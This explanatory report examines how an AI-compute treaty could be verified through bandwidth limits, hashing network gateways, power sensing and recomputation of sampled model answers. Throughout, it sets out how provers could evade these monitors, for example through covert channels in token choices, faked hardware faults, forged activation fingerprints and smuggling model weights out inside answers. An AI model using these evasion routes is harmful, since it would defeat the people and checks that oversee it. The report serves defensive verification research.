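Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Engineers are getting better at training over slow connections, so Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheat could reduce training traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would still make such a run roughly 100 times slower. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so the operator would need a physical switch that occasionally restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and visiting inspectors could check the switch and look for secret connections.

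This is probably the least intrusive measure in this section for users. The inspector needs to know how the cables run and which way the switch points, and neither reveals anything about a conversation.

But the limit does not stop training inside a pod. A pod of 128 chips is larger than the hidden 1% of the example service, so pods of this size could not by themselves enforce a cap as low as the MIRI draft's. Smaller pods would help, but they would make inference on large models less efficient. Scher and Thiergart also worry that companies may shift to training methods that use most of their computing to generate practice text for a model to learn from. Much of that "training" is really inference, so slow links would barely hinder it.

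The limit also suits text much better than images. A one-megabyte image would take up a pod's entire outgoing link for eight seconds. Scher and Thiergart suggest that some pods could handle images and video under additional oversight, which would subject users of those services to closer inspection.

### Whether the signals are harmless to users

People who work on verification often present physical sensors as good for confidentiality. FAR.AI, a research organisation, notes in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that such sensors produce noisy, coarse data, which can be an advantage where states fear leaking commercially valuable information. That is reasonable for a meter on a whole building, but less obviously true of a probe like Kimpson's, which took 200,000 readings a second from one chip.

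Researchers have recovered text from physical signals in easier conditions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports that electromagnetic emissions from a small device running a language model revealed some of the words it generated and the general meaning of users' prompts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied models that send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, they recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from a record of which subnetworks the model used. They obtained that record directly, but they warn that physical signals might leak it.

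Neither experiment recovered text from the power cable of a data-centre chip. Such a chip usually handles many users' requests at once, which should make recovering text much harder. But if an inspectorate stores raw, high-speed recordings for years, someone could eventually find a way to extract text from them.

The evidence is much stronger for network traffic. Encryption hides the words of a conversation, but not the size of each packet or when it is sent. Most chat services send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it, so the packets' sizes and timing depend partly on the answer.

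In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much that pattern reveals. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering, in 100 different phrasings, and mixed these conversations with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then tried to pick out the money-laundering conversations from encrypted traffic alone. They estimated that, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 were about money laundering, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations on 17 of the 28 models without wrongly flagging any others.

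One in 10,000 conversations on the example service is 100,000 a day, so the observer would identify 5,000 to 20,000 of them. The estimate extrapolates from a much smaller test, and real traffic is messier than test traffic. But the observer needs no access to the service's computers. An inspector who recorded the timing and size of every packet at the entrance to a data centre would have the same kind of data about all its users.

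OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025, while some other companies declined or never replied. One common defence adds a random amount of meaningless data to each piece of an answer. In a test on one model, it lowered the main accuracy score of McDonald and Bar Or's attack from 97.5% to 92.9%. They judged that the remaining risk probably couldn't be exploited in practice with the techniques then known. However, *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports recovering an average of about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations, despite the defences that providers had added. *Mirage* (2026) addresses a related leak, describing a way to delay certain responses so that their speed doesn't reveal what other users have recently asked.

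### How much detail an inspector needs

The same details that expose users can help an inspector. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected encrypted traffic from 60,000 conversations with ten fairly small models. They tried to identify the model that wrote each answer, which an inspector might want to know, and the user's type of request, from six categories such as writing code or summarising a text.

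| What the observer has | Identifies the model (of 10) | Identifies the kind of request (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed pattern of each answer | 87% | 67% |
| Total size of each answer | 23% | 37% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% | 17% |

Replacing the detailed pattern with a total protects the user but removes most of the evidence about the model. An operator could also disguise the pattern. When Pouryousef and colleagues reworded the prompts, the accuracy of a similar test for identifying the model fell from 93% to 70%. I would therefore not give inspectors packet-level records for this purpose, since the records would greatly reduce users' privacy and a determined state could probably make the evidence unreliable.

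Power measurements allow a better compromise between detecting hidden runs and protecting users' privacy. A meter on the example service's main supply would measure the combined power of 10,000 chips, which start about 5,800 new answers every half second. Extracting one person's question from that reading seems infeasible. To detect a small hidden run, the inspector might need a meter for each group of 128 chips, which would start about 74 answers every half second. A probe on each chip would have the best chance of finding the run, but it would protect users least because each reading would combine the fewest answers.

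Kimpson and colleagues found that their site-wide detector needs readings averaged over no more than half a second, because longer averages smooth out the rhythm of training. Hourly totals would protect privacy well but be almost useless for this test. The sensor could instead analyse the fast signal on the spot, delete it within minutes and send the inspector only an alarm or an hourly count. Both governments would need to examine the device to make sure that it sends nothing else, which is why the AViD report suggests open-source sensor designs. Once the sensor deletes the signal, the inspector can't go back and check whether an alarm was justified.

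Traffic totals can be much coarser. To check a bandwidth limit, an inspector needs only the total data leaving each pod, not a record of individual connections. But a total protects people's privacy only when it covers many of them. If a hospital rents a pod for its own staff, or only three people are using a service at four in the morning, the total may closely reflect one person's activity. The treaty could require the device to withhold or merge any figure that covers fewer than, say, 1,000 users, but the device would need a trustworthy count of users, which the operator would normally supply.

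## Committing to all network traffic without reading it

Detailed traffic records expose users, but an inspector can learn little from coarse totals about what the machines computed. To avoid both problems, a device on the cable can hash everything that enters and leaves a data centre. The verifier stores the hashes, and the company keeps the conversations. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the traffic behind it, and the company can't substitute anything else.

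Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a "Secure Gateway Device" to commit to all network traffic without reading it. It extends the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of taps to record trading traffic, in a business where some traders try to hide what they do.

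A secret computation is of little use to a prover who can't get the results out. If declared work accounts for everything that leaves the building, no undeclared results are getting out. The gateway therefore has to record the content of the traffic and remove the places around that content where someone could hide a message.

### One request through the gateway

Suppose a user asks the example service whether two medicines are safe to take together.

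1. The request arrives encrypted, and one of the company's servers at the edge of the data centre decrypts it.
2. The readable request enters the gateway in packets. Each packet has headers with delivery information, and the sender's software can choose some of the header values freely. A component called an active warden overwrites those values with random ones. It keeps a table of the originals so that the reply still reaches the user.
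3. The warden holds the packets for a few hundredths of a second and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can also carry a message.
4. A hash processor hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets, perhaps 100 at a time, and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.
5. The request goes on to a chip, which writes the answer. The answer leaves through the same gateway, which hashes it too.
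6. The company stores the request, the answer and a note of which hashes cover them. The verifier stores the hashes and their arrival times.

One hash can cover packets from more than one conversation. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. When the verifier challenges that hash, the company has to send both conversations to a sealed computing cluster, which rebuilds the 150 packets, hashes them and compares the result with the original hash. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes putting this cluster inside the company's own data centre, so that conversations never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

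The verifier can tell how busy the service is from the flow of hashes, but should learn nothing about what anyone wrote. Users' privacy depends on how much text each hash covers, because the gateway does not add the secret random number that hides a short message in an ordinary commitment. If each hash covered one predictable packet containing a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this, since the verifier would have to guess all of them correctly at once.

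### Glass and coin flips instead of a trusted chip

The hash processor handles conversations in readable form, and the verifier must be confident that the processor works correctly. A company would be reckless to let a rival government's chip read its customers' messages and send data out of the building unsupervised. The verifier has just as little reason to trust a chip supplied by the company.

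Inspecting the chip isn't enough to show that it can be trusted. Cankaya cites a demonstration that a chip can be sabotaged during manufacture without adding components, in a way that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

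The gateway instead uses optical splitters to let each side check the other's devices. A simple splitter consists of two glass fibres fused together, so that part of the light continues down each one. It contains no chip or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes gives the company a copy of everything the verifier receives. The company hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the result with that copy. If the verifier's processor included a few words of a conversation in its output, the company would see the difference.

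The processor could still signal through the timing of the hashes or through slight changes in the light. To prevent this, a device that the company controls receives the hashes and resends them on a regular schedule. The company could alter the hashes there, so a second splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's processor.

The company and the verifier generate the random header values together, because either side could hide a message in values it chose alone. The values also can't follow a predictable rule, or outsiders could hijack users' connections. Each side's device picks a string of bits and sends the other a commitment to it, and then both reveal their strings. The devices combine the strings with XOR, which gives 1 wherever the bits differ. If the company picked 0110 and the verifier picked 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can control the result, because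 each had to commit before seeing the other's string. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that users don't have to wait for them, and both sides can use splitters to check that the warden used the right ones.

A malicious device can still leak one bit by producing a wrong hash on purpose, since the fault itself can serve as a signal. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

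### Proving that one record belongs to the commitment

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing every hash from a data centre with 100,000 chips would take up to 200 petabytes a year in the worst case, with one hash for every token. A Merkle tree can reduce what the verifier has to keep to a single hash per day.

To build a tree over four records, the tap hashes each record to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It hashes these in pairs to get A = H(h₁, h₂) and B = H(h₃, h₄), then computes the root, R = H(A, B). The verifier keeps only R. If it later challenges record 3, the company supplies the record along with h₄ and A. The verifier, or the sealed cluster on its behalf, hashes the record to get h₃, computes B = H(h₃, h₄), and then computes H(A, B). If the result is R, the record was in the tree when the tap computed the root.

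The proof grows slowly as the number of records increases, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. A tree for a billion records has about 30 levels, so a proof needs about 30 extra hashes, or 960 bytes. The company also has to prove how many records the tree contains, so that the verifier can choose among all of them.

The published gateway design uses a plain list of hashes. A reader of Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* pointed out that the verifier could store only the roots of hash trees, since any later check needs the original traffic anyway. Cankaya suggests that taps could sign the roots of a tree that grows as traffic arrives. A company that dropped some hashes on their way to the verifier would then leave a visible gap.

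### No other way out of the building

All of this fails if data can leave the building by another route. Cankaya and colleagues assume that every cable to the outside passes through a gateway and that someone monitors the site, but they leave the monitoring to others. According to Cankaya, guards, cameras or sensors would continuously cover the perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. Other sensors would detect suspicious radio and sound signals and send the verifier only an alarm.

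Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the materials for the taps would cost $885,000 at a site with 200,000 chips that cost about $9.3 billion, even if traffic is 100 times heavier than expected. The estimate excludes physical security.

Some covert channels would remain even at a well-guarded site. The published estimates vary enormously in size:

| Covert channel | Estimated size | Defence |
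|---|---|---|
| Free header values | About 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second | The warden overwrites them |
| Number of packets in each time window | About 1,900 bits a second on one fast link | A fixed number per connection |
| Order of packets | Potentially very large | A fixed order |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day for 200,000 chips | Checks on the failure rate, plus artificial failures |
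| Radio signals from memory chips | About 1,000 bits a second at three metres | Shielding and jamming |
| The model's choice of words | About 40 million bits a second for 200,000 chips | Exact recomputation |

At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 4,000-byte answer would take 32 seconds. The defences are therefore much better at stopping a prover from smuggling out a model than a short, valuable result. The model's choice of words is by far the largest measured channel, and the gateway can't close it alone.

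The design also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because users can type whatever they like. It doesn't directly prevent a secret computation inside the building either. A state could train a forbidden model on the hidden 1% of the example service's chips and keep the model on a disk there until the state was ready to abandon the treaty. Taps on the cables between chips might catch the training. Cankaya estimates that the taps would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's price, but they would capture only random samples of the traffic and couldn't easily reach the copper cables within a rack.

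### What engineers have built so far

When Cankaya and colleagues published their design in April 2026, nobody had validated the complete device empirically. They had a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. Other researchers had built active wardens that ran at 100 gigabits a second, but had assumed that a single owner trusted the device. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

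Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has since tested the hashing step on live traffic. It connected a server with a 32-core processor to a 400-gigabit link, about as fast as the links inside current AI data centres. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but fell behind when they were 512 bytes or shorter. A chat service that streams one token at a time sends packets of roughly 200 bytes, but it produces much less traffic than the link can carry. Scaling down Cankaya's estimate for a larger site gives about 30 gigabits a second for the example service's 10,000 chips.

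The choice of hash function may be a bigger problem. The fastest functions in Amodo's test mix a secret key into each hash. In the gateway design, the company has to recompute every hash to check the verifier's processor, so it would need that key. But with AES-GMAC, one of the fast functions, anyone who knows the key can construct different traffic that has the same hash, so the company could answer a challenge with forged traffic. BLAKE3, the one function in the test that works without a key, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

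Specialised hardware could solve this, such as an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a $4,000 FPGA could compute a standard keyless hash at 410 gigabits a second with about 13% of its capacity. Amodo Design plans to build an FPGA version because it doubts that a full server on every link would be acceptable at a site with more than 10,000 links.

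The firm is also building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a separate test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Much of the remaining work is at an early stage. Amodo rated only four of the 17 necessary engineering workstreams as active, according to the description of *Fides*, a software testbed that uses simulated workloads.

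### Keeping the evidence means keeping the conversations

Hashing keeps conversations away from the verifier, but it requires the company to store them. A company that has deleted a conversation can't reproduce its hash, and under Cankaya's rules it fails the challenge outright if the original is missing. The verifier can't tell a deletion that protected a user from one that destroyed evidence. The basic design therefore rules out zero data retention and any delete button that takes effect immediately.

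Cost would do little to limit how long companies keep the data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips would come to at most 1,260 petabytes. Storing that much would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. If the example service stored only text and rebuilt the rest of each packet when needed, a year of conversations would fit on 52 of those drives, for about €26,000. The verifier would also have a reason to ask for long storage, since future software may find cheating in old records that today's software misses.

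Such an archive would attract the thieves and court orders that already threaten company logs. Cankaya argues that unencrypted traffic inside a data centre need not compromise customers' privacy, because privacy-focused providers protect it with measures such as keeping no logs and erasing data immediately. But a company that has to answer challenges can't use those measures. Cankaya's stronger point is that taps could help expose a company that secretly sends customers' data elsewhere, though they would not stop its employees from reading the archive on site.

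Grouping packets from several users into one hash makes deletion harder still. In the 150-packet example, deleting one user's 70-token answer would also prevent the company from reproducing the hash that covers another user's 120-token answer, destroying evidence about that conversation. The gateway could avoid this by hashing each conversation separately, with a secret random number, and placing the hashes in a Merkle tree. The company could then delete one conversation but keep its hash, and the proofs for the others would still work. However, the gateway would have to recognise where each conversation begins and ends. Cankaya prefers a tap too simple to do that, because more complex logic gives attackers more to exploit.

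In the EU, the right to erasure does not apply when EU or national law requires a company to keep the data, so a treaty written into law could prevent users from having their data deleted. But a duty to keep everyone's conversations would face the same objection that ended the EU's metadata retention directive in 2014, and the objection would be stronger because the duty would cover content.

### Ways to delete sooner

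The simplest remedy is a short challenge window. The verifier could draw its random sample every hour, as soon as it has that hour's hashes, and the company would then keep the sampled records and delete everything else. With 3,200 challenges a day and 4,000 bytes per challenge, it would retain about 13 megabytes of each day's text instead of 4 terabytes. The real figure would be higher, because a hash can cover parts of several conversations and a chat request often includes the whole conversation so far. Drawing the sample early doesn't help the company cheat, because the hashes have already fixed every record.

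The drawback is that the verifier can't later examine traffic it didn't sample. If a whistleblower reveals in March that the company ran a forbidden model in January, only January's random sample is left. Keeping the traffic for two weeks would allow some time for an investigation. It would change little for ordinary ChatGPT users, whose deleted chats OpenAI normally erases within 30 days, but it would end zero retention for the businesses that rely on it.

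The company could make deletion more thorough by encrypting each day's records under a new key and destroying the key when the window closes. Every copy would then be unreadable, including forgotten backups. The verifier could no longer check those records, just as with ordinary deletion. Until the key is destroyed, the company can still read the records, and a court can order it to do so. Nobody can prove afterwards that the company didn't keep a copy of the key.

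The two sides could split the key so that only the sealed cluster can combine the halves. Users would then be safe as long as either side destroyed its half. But if the verifier lost its half, an honest company could not answer a challenge, and a dishonest company could destroy its own half and claim to have lost it by accident.

A third option is to place the tap where the traffic is still encrypted. The gateway would hash the encrypted data, so even a compromised tap would never handle a readable conversation. Cankaya and colleagues allow for this if the company stores the session keys, the temporary keys that protect each connection, and supplies them when the verifier issues a challenge. However, modern encryption deliberately discards session keys so that a later break-in can't expose old conversations, and storing them removes that protection. A prover who chooses the keys freely could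 also hide messages in them, so the two sides might have to generate them by coin flip. According to Cankaya and colleagues, companies often decrypt traffic before it reaches the data centre, so some would also need to rearrange their networks.

If the company destroys the session keys instead, users' data is truly deleted, and the verifier has proof only that some encrypted data passed through at a certain time. The same happens if the keys exist only inside a secure enclave that the company can't open. The verifier could still measure how much data moved, but not check which model wrote an answer or whether the answer concealed something else.

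Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that may be enough for a treaty that only restricts large training runs. The design adds random routing to slow links like those Scher and Thiergart propose, so each user's request goes to a randomly chosen pod. It involves no traffic analysis or recomputation, so the company would not have to keep conversations as evidence. But it would not show an inspector which model the chips were running.

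## Recomputing a random sample of answers

A hash from the gateway can show that the company has kept the true record of an answer, but not which model wrote it. Aggregate figures can't show this either, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that figures such as the share of computing that goes to training are not enough to stop covert development. To check an individual answer, someone has to run the declared model on the same input and compare the results. Checking a billion answers a day this way could take thousands of extra chips, but a small random sample is enough to expose widespread cheating.

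### Rerunning one answer

Suppose the verifier challenges the service's answer about the two medicines.

1. Before anyone picks a record, the company commits to its workload declaration, which gives the model, software version, settings and seed for every answer. Otherwise it could wait for the challenge and then search for a model or seed that fits.
2. The two sides generate a random number together, and that number selects one of the hashes from the gateway.
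3. The company sends the prompt and answer to the sealed cluster, which hashes them to confirm that they are the original ones. The cluster also hashes the model's weights and looks for the result on the list of permitted models.
4. The cluster runs the model on the prompt with the recorded seed and compares the tokens.
5. The verifier learns whether the answer passed.

The cluster can usually check an answer by feeding the prompt and the recorded answer into the model together. In one pass, the model computes which token it would have chosen at each position, given the recorded text up to that point. If the cluster wrote the answer again from the beginning, a single different token could change everything after it, because each token depends on the ones before. Chips also process existing text faster than they write new text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*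 (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the advantage at three to ten times.

Besides the earlier conversation, the rerun may need documents the user uploaded or notes the service keeps about the user. Challenging one answer can therefore put much more of the user's data into the cluster than a single question.

### What 3,200 samples can find

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier draws k records at random, the chance of drawing at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges when 0.1% of records are false:

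- Chance that one drawn record is true: 0.999
- Chance that all 3,200 are true: 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04
- Chance of drawing at least one false record: 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, or 96%

The computation needed for checking barely grows with traffic, because the formula does not include the total number of answers. 3,200 challenges work about equally well for a service that produces ten million answers a day and one that produces a trillion. In the example service, where each chip produces 100,000 answers a day, 3,200 answers are about 46 minutes of one chip's work. The cluster would still need enough chips to hold the model, which for a one-terabyte model means at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

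The chance that the verifier draws any given answer is 3,200 in a billion, or about 3 in a million. If someone sent the service 20 messages a day for a year, there would be about a 2.3% chance that the verifier would draw at least one of the answers.

The same arithmetic protects small-scale cheating. The table assumes 3,200 challenges a day and a rerun that always recognises a false record:

| Share of records that are false | False answers a day | Chance of catching one in a day | Chance in 30 days |
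|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 96% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 27% | 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 3% | 62% |

A state that took only 1,000 answers a day from a forbidden model, perhaps for a small weapons laboratory, would have a 0.3% chance of being caught each day and a 69% chance over a year. If it needed just one answer, it would almost certainly escape detection. Sampling therefore suits a treaty that limits large-scale use of computers, but is a poor way to prevent a single dangerous act.

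The fraction p also counts records rather than computing. One long answer can use as much chip time as thousands of short ones, so a cheat could hide a lot of computing in a few records. The verifier could instead draw records with probability proportional to their declared chip time. If false records made up 1% of the declared chip time, 320 challenges would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

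### What a matching rerun leaves open

Sampling can't find computation that has no record. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists sampled recomputation as a method to use alongside measures that account for undeclared computation.

A company can also exaggerate how much computing its declared work required. Baker and colleagues worry that it could claim to have run a job more often than it did, or submit code containing calculations that don't affect the result and then skip them. The output is still correct, so comparing outputs doesn't expose the deception, and the company gains chip time that its declarations appear to explain. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations the hardest of these tricks to counter. A power meter could help, since chips that skip work tend to draw less electricity, but energy per operation varies widely, which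 limits how much an inspector can infer.

Finally, a match proves only that a certain program produced a certain output, and that program might be part of a training run. This is easy to rule out when the treaty lists the permitted weights and code, but harder when the company wants to keep its programs secret from the verifier. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes to check that the work consists of small, separate pieces, as inference naturally does and large training runs cannot. The intuition is that each answer depends on its own prompt and a fixed set of weights, whereas each step of training builds on all the steps before it. A verifier who could confirm this separation would not have to know what the pieces are.

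### Why honest reruns differ

Ordinary AI software often gives slightly different results when it repeats the same calculation. The main cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting with 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Chips keep more digits, but they add up billions of numbers for every token.

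Different generations of chips and versions of the software add the numbers in different orders. The order can also change from one second to the next on the same machine, because a chip processes requests from many users in a batch and the software picks the fastest method of adding for that batch size. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through a large model that always chose its top-scoring token. The model produced 80 different answers.

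These differences rarely change any given token, but an answer contains hundreds of tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr reran honest answers from four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of the tokens differed, and between 41% and 87% of the answers contained at least one difference. If the verifier required a perfect match, an honest company could fail about 1,300 to 2,800 of its 3,200 daily challenges.

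### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR to tell rounding differences from real ones. It uses the same seed as the software that generated the answer. Such software commonly chooses a token by adding a random number, which depends on the seed, to the model's score for each possible token and picking the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can add the same random numbers.

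Suppose the rerun gives "safe" a total of 8.42 and "fine" 8.41, and the company's answer contains "fine". A tiny rounding error could have reversed the order, so this mismatch means little. If "fine" had a total of 3.10, rounding would be very unlikely to explain the mismatch. DiFR measures these gaps and averages them over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, running them on different chips and with different software. When the company was honest, over 98% of tokens matched. They then deliberately introduced faults, including quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. A quantised model needs less chip time, so a company that secretly used one could divert the time saved to something else. After 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the declared model almost perfectly. It needed 1,000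 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which only the model's working memory of the conversation used fewer bits.

With this method, the company does no extra computing and only has to record its seeds. Without the seed, a verifier can check only whether the answer was likely, and Karvonen and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could defeat that test with a simple change to its settings.

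DiFR is meant mainly for checking that a service works as advertised, and a treaty is a harder case. If the company compresses its model for every user, the verifier can pool all 3,200 samples and will have far more tokens than it needs to detect this. But if only 0.1% of the answers are false, about three of the samples will be, and averaging them with thousands of honest ones would hide them, so the verifier has to detect each false answer individually. It could probably detect an answer from an entirely different model, but it might miss one from a slightly altered version of the permitted model.

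False alarms make this worse. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the verifier tested each answer separately at that rate, it would get about 32 false alarms a day along with the three real ones. An inspector could investigate many of these alarms without reading any text, by checking the size of the gaps or repeating the rerun on another machine. But the alarms would create regular pressure to let a person read the conversations.

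Recomputing answers would also flag honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens. Under a treaty, a rival government might have mistaken it for cheating.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Comparing tokens often misses small changes to a model, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same ones. Activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to each token, reveal smaller changes. Storing all of them would take too much space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) keeps a fingerprint of the largest ones, which rounding affects least. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed for all the activations. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the fingerprints would be about twice as large as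 the answers.

To check an answer, the verifier runs the model over the recorded text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. In tests on three models and thousands of answers, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found the method less reliable at detecting small changes such as quantisation, because it applies one fixed threshold to all models. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods.

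Fingerprints have a serious weakness for a treaty that allows only listed models. They show that a text and a set of activations match, but not that the model wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider can take text from anywhere, run the listed model over it and record a valid fingerprint. The extra computing this takes deters a company that cheats to save money, but it would not deter a state that wants to use a forbidden model. The verifier would therefore also need the seed, to check how the model chose each token.

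The fingerprints may also be private data. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of a text from a record of which parts of a model had processed it, so it would be unwise to assume that fingerprints given to an inspector reveal nothing.

### Making reruns exact

Engineers can instead eliminate the rounding differences by writing software that always adds numbers in the same order, regardless of batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early version. With that loss, the example service would need 2,500 more chips to keep up with demand. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports minimal overhead for its more recent software, so the slowdown may no longer be much of an obstacle.

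Cankaya found that even this may be unnecessary. He ran ordinary AI software on several types of Nvidia chip and got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever he kept these conditions the same:

- the type of chip
- the software versions
- the number format of the weights
- the way the model was split across chips
- the number of requests in the batch

The exception was some software for compressed models, which added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of the conditions stay fixed while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but the company can record it as a whole number for each step.

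In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests in the batch could affect an answer, but their content never did. This matters for privacy because the verifier can fill the batch with dummy text instead of other users' conversations. The result may not hold for every model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that in models made of many specialised subnetworks, one user's tokens can compete with another's for limited space. The verifier might then need several other conversations to rerun one exactly.

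An exact rerun also has to generate the answer token by token, because processing the finished text in one pass involves slightly different calculations. This takes more chip time, but the sample is small. Even if each rerun took as much chip time as 100 ordinary answers, 3,200 reruns would occupy only about three chips for a day.

The obvious way to reproduce an Nvidia chip's rounding is to use the same kind of chip, but a verifier may not trust it. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the calculation for four types of Nvidia chip. He tested it mostly on separate parts of a model with 4 billion weights, along with one pass through the whole model. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Such programs are probably far too slow to recompute whole answers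 from a leading model, but they could settle a dispute about a few tokens.

*Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) proposes accepting any result within a calculated margin of error instead of requiring an exact match, on the grounds that users rarely notice small rounding differences. That is sensible for a customer who wants to know whether a provider is running the right model, but a treaty verifier has to consider that someone could use the margin to hide information.

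### How much could hide in the remainder

Reruns also limit the largest covert channel at the gateway, the model's choice of words. If the rerun shows exactly which token the model should have chosen, that token cannot carry a message. If two tokens are equally plausible, the choice between them can carry one bit. In general, when the rerun gives the recorded token a probability of q, the unexplained information in that token is −log₂ q bits.

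*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds a verification scheme on this idea. The verifier records commitments to all traffic, then challenges the prover to show that a permitted computation would have produced a randomly chosen output from the recorded inputs. The better the permitted computation predicts the output, the less capacity remains for sending out the results of secret work. The verifier only has to show that very little could be hidden. The scheme is still a design, with a plan for a prototype.

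Rinberg and colleagues had already applied similar reasoning to an attacker who has taken over a company's servers and wants to smuggle out the model's weights. Companies can limit how much data leaves their buildings, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic does so. But companies still have to send answers to users, and the attacker could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. In the scheme Rinberg and colleagues propose, the company logs every answer, and an isolated server reruns a random subset. For a model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of one.

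The false-alarm rate behind that result is unclear because Rinberg and colleagues give it as 0.01 (1%) in one place and 0.01% in another. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of tokens, about 95% of honest 300-token answers would contain a flagged token, compared with about 3% if it wrongly flagged 0.01%.

One token can carry roughly 17 bits, so 0.5% of that is a little under 0.1 bits. This sounds negligible until one multiplies it by the output of a large data centre:

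- 200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens a second = 400 million tokens a second
- 400 million × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits a second, or 5 megabytes

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be copied out in a little over two days. The example service, with 10,000 chips at 1,000 tokens a second, is much smaller. Its remainder would be about a million bits a second, so copying out the same model would take about three months.

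These figures are upper limits, and a real attacker would probably achieve less. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues show that combining weak evidence from many answers can lower them. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer differs from its rerun in ways that honest answers seldom do, and otherwise falls or stays the same. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200, which keeps the chance of it ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long it runs. In simulated sequences of 250 answers, it raised no false alarms and caught the less informed of two kinds of attacker after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token.

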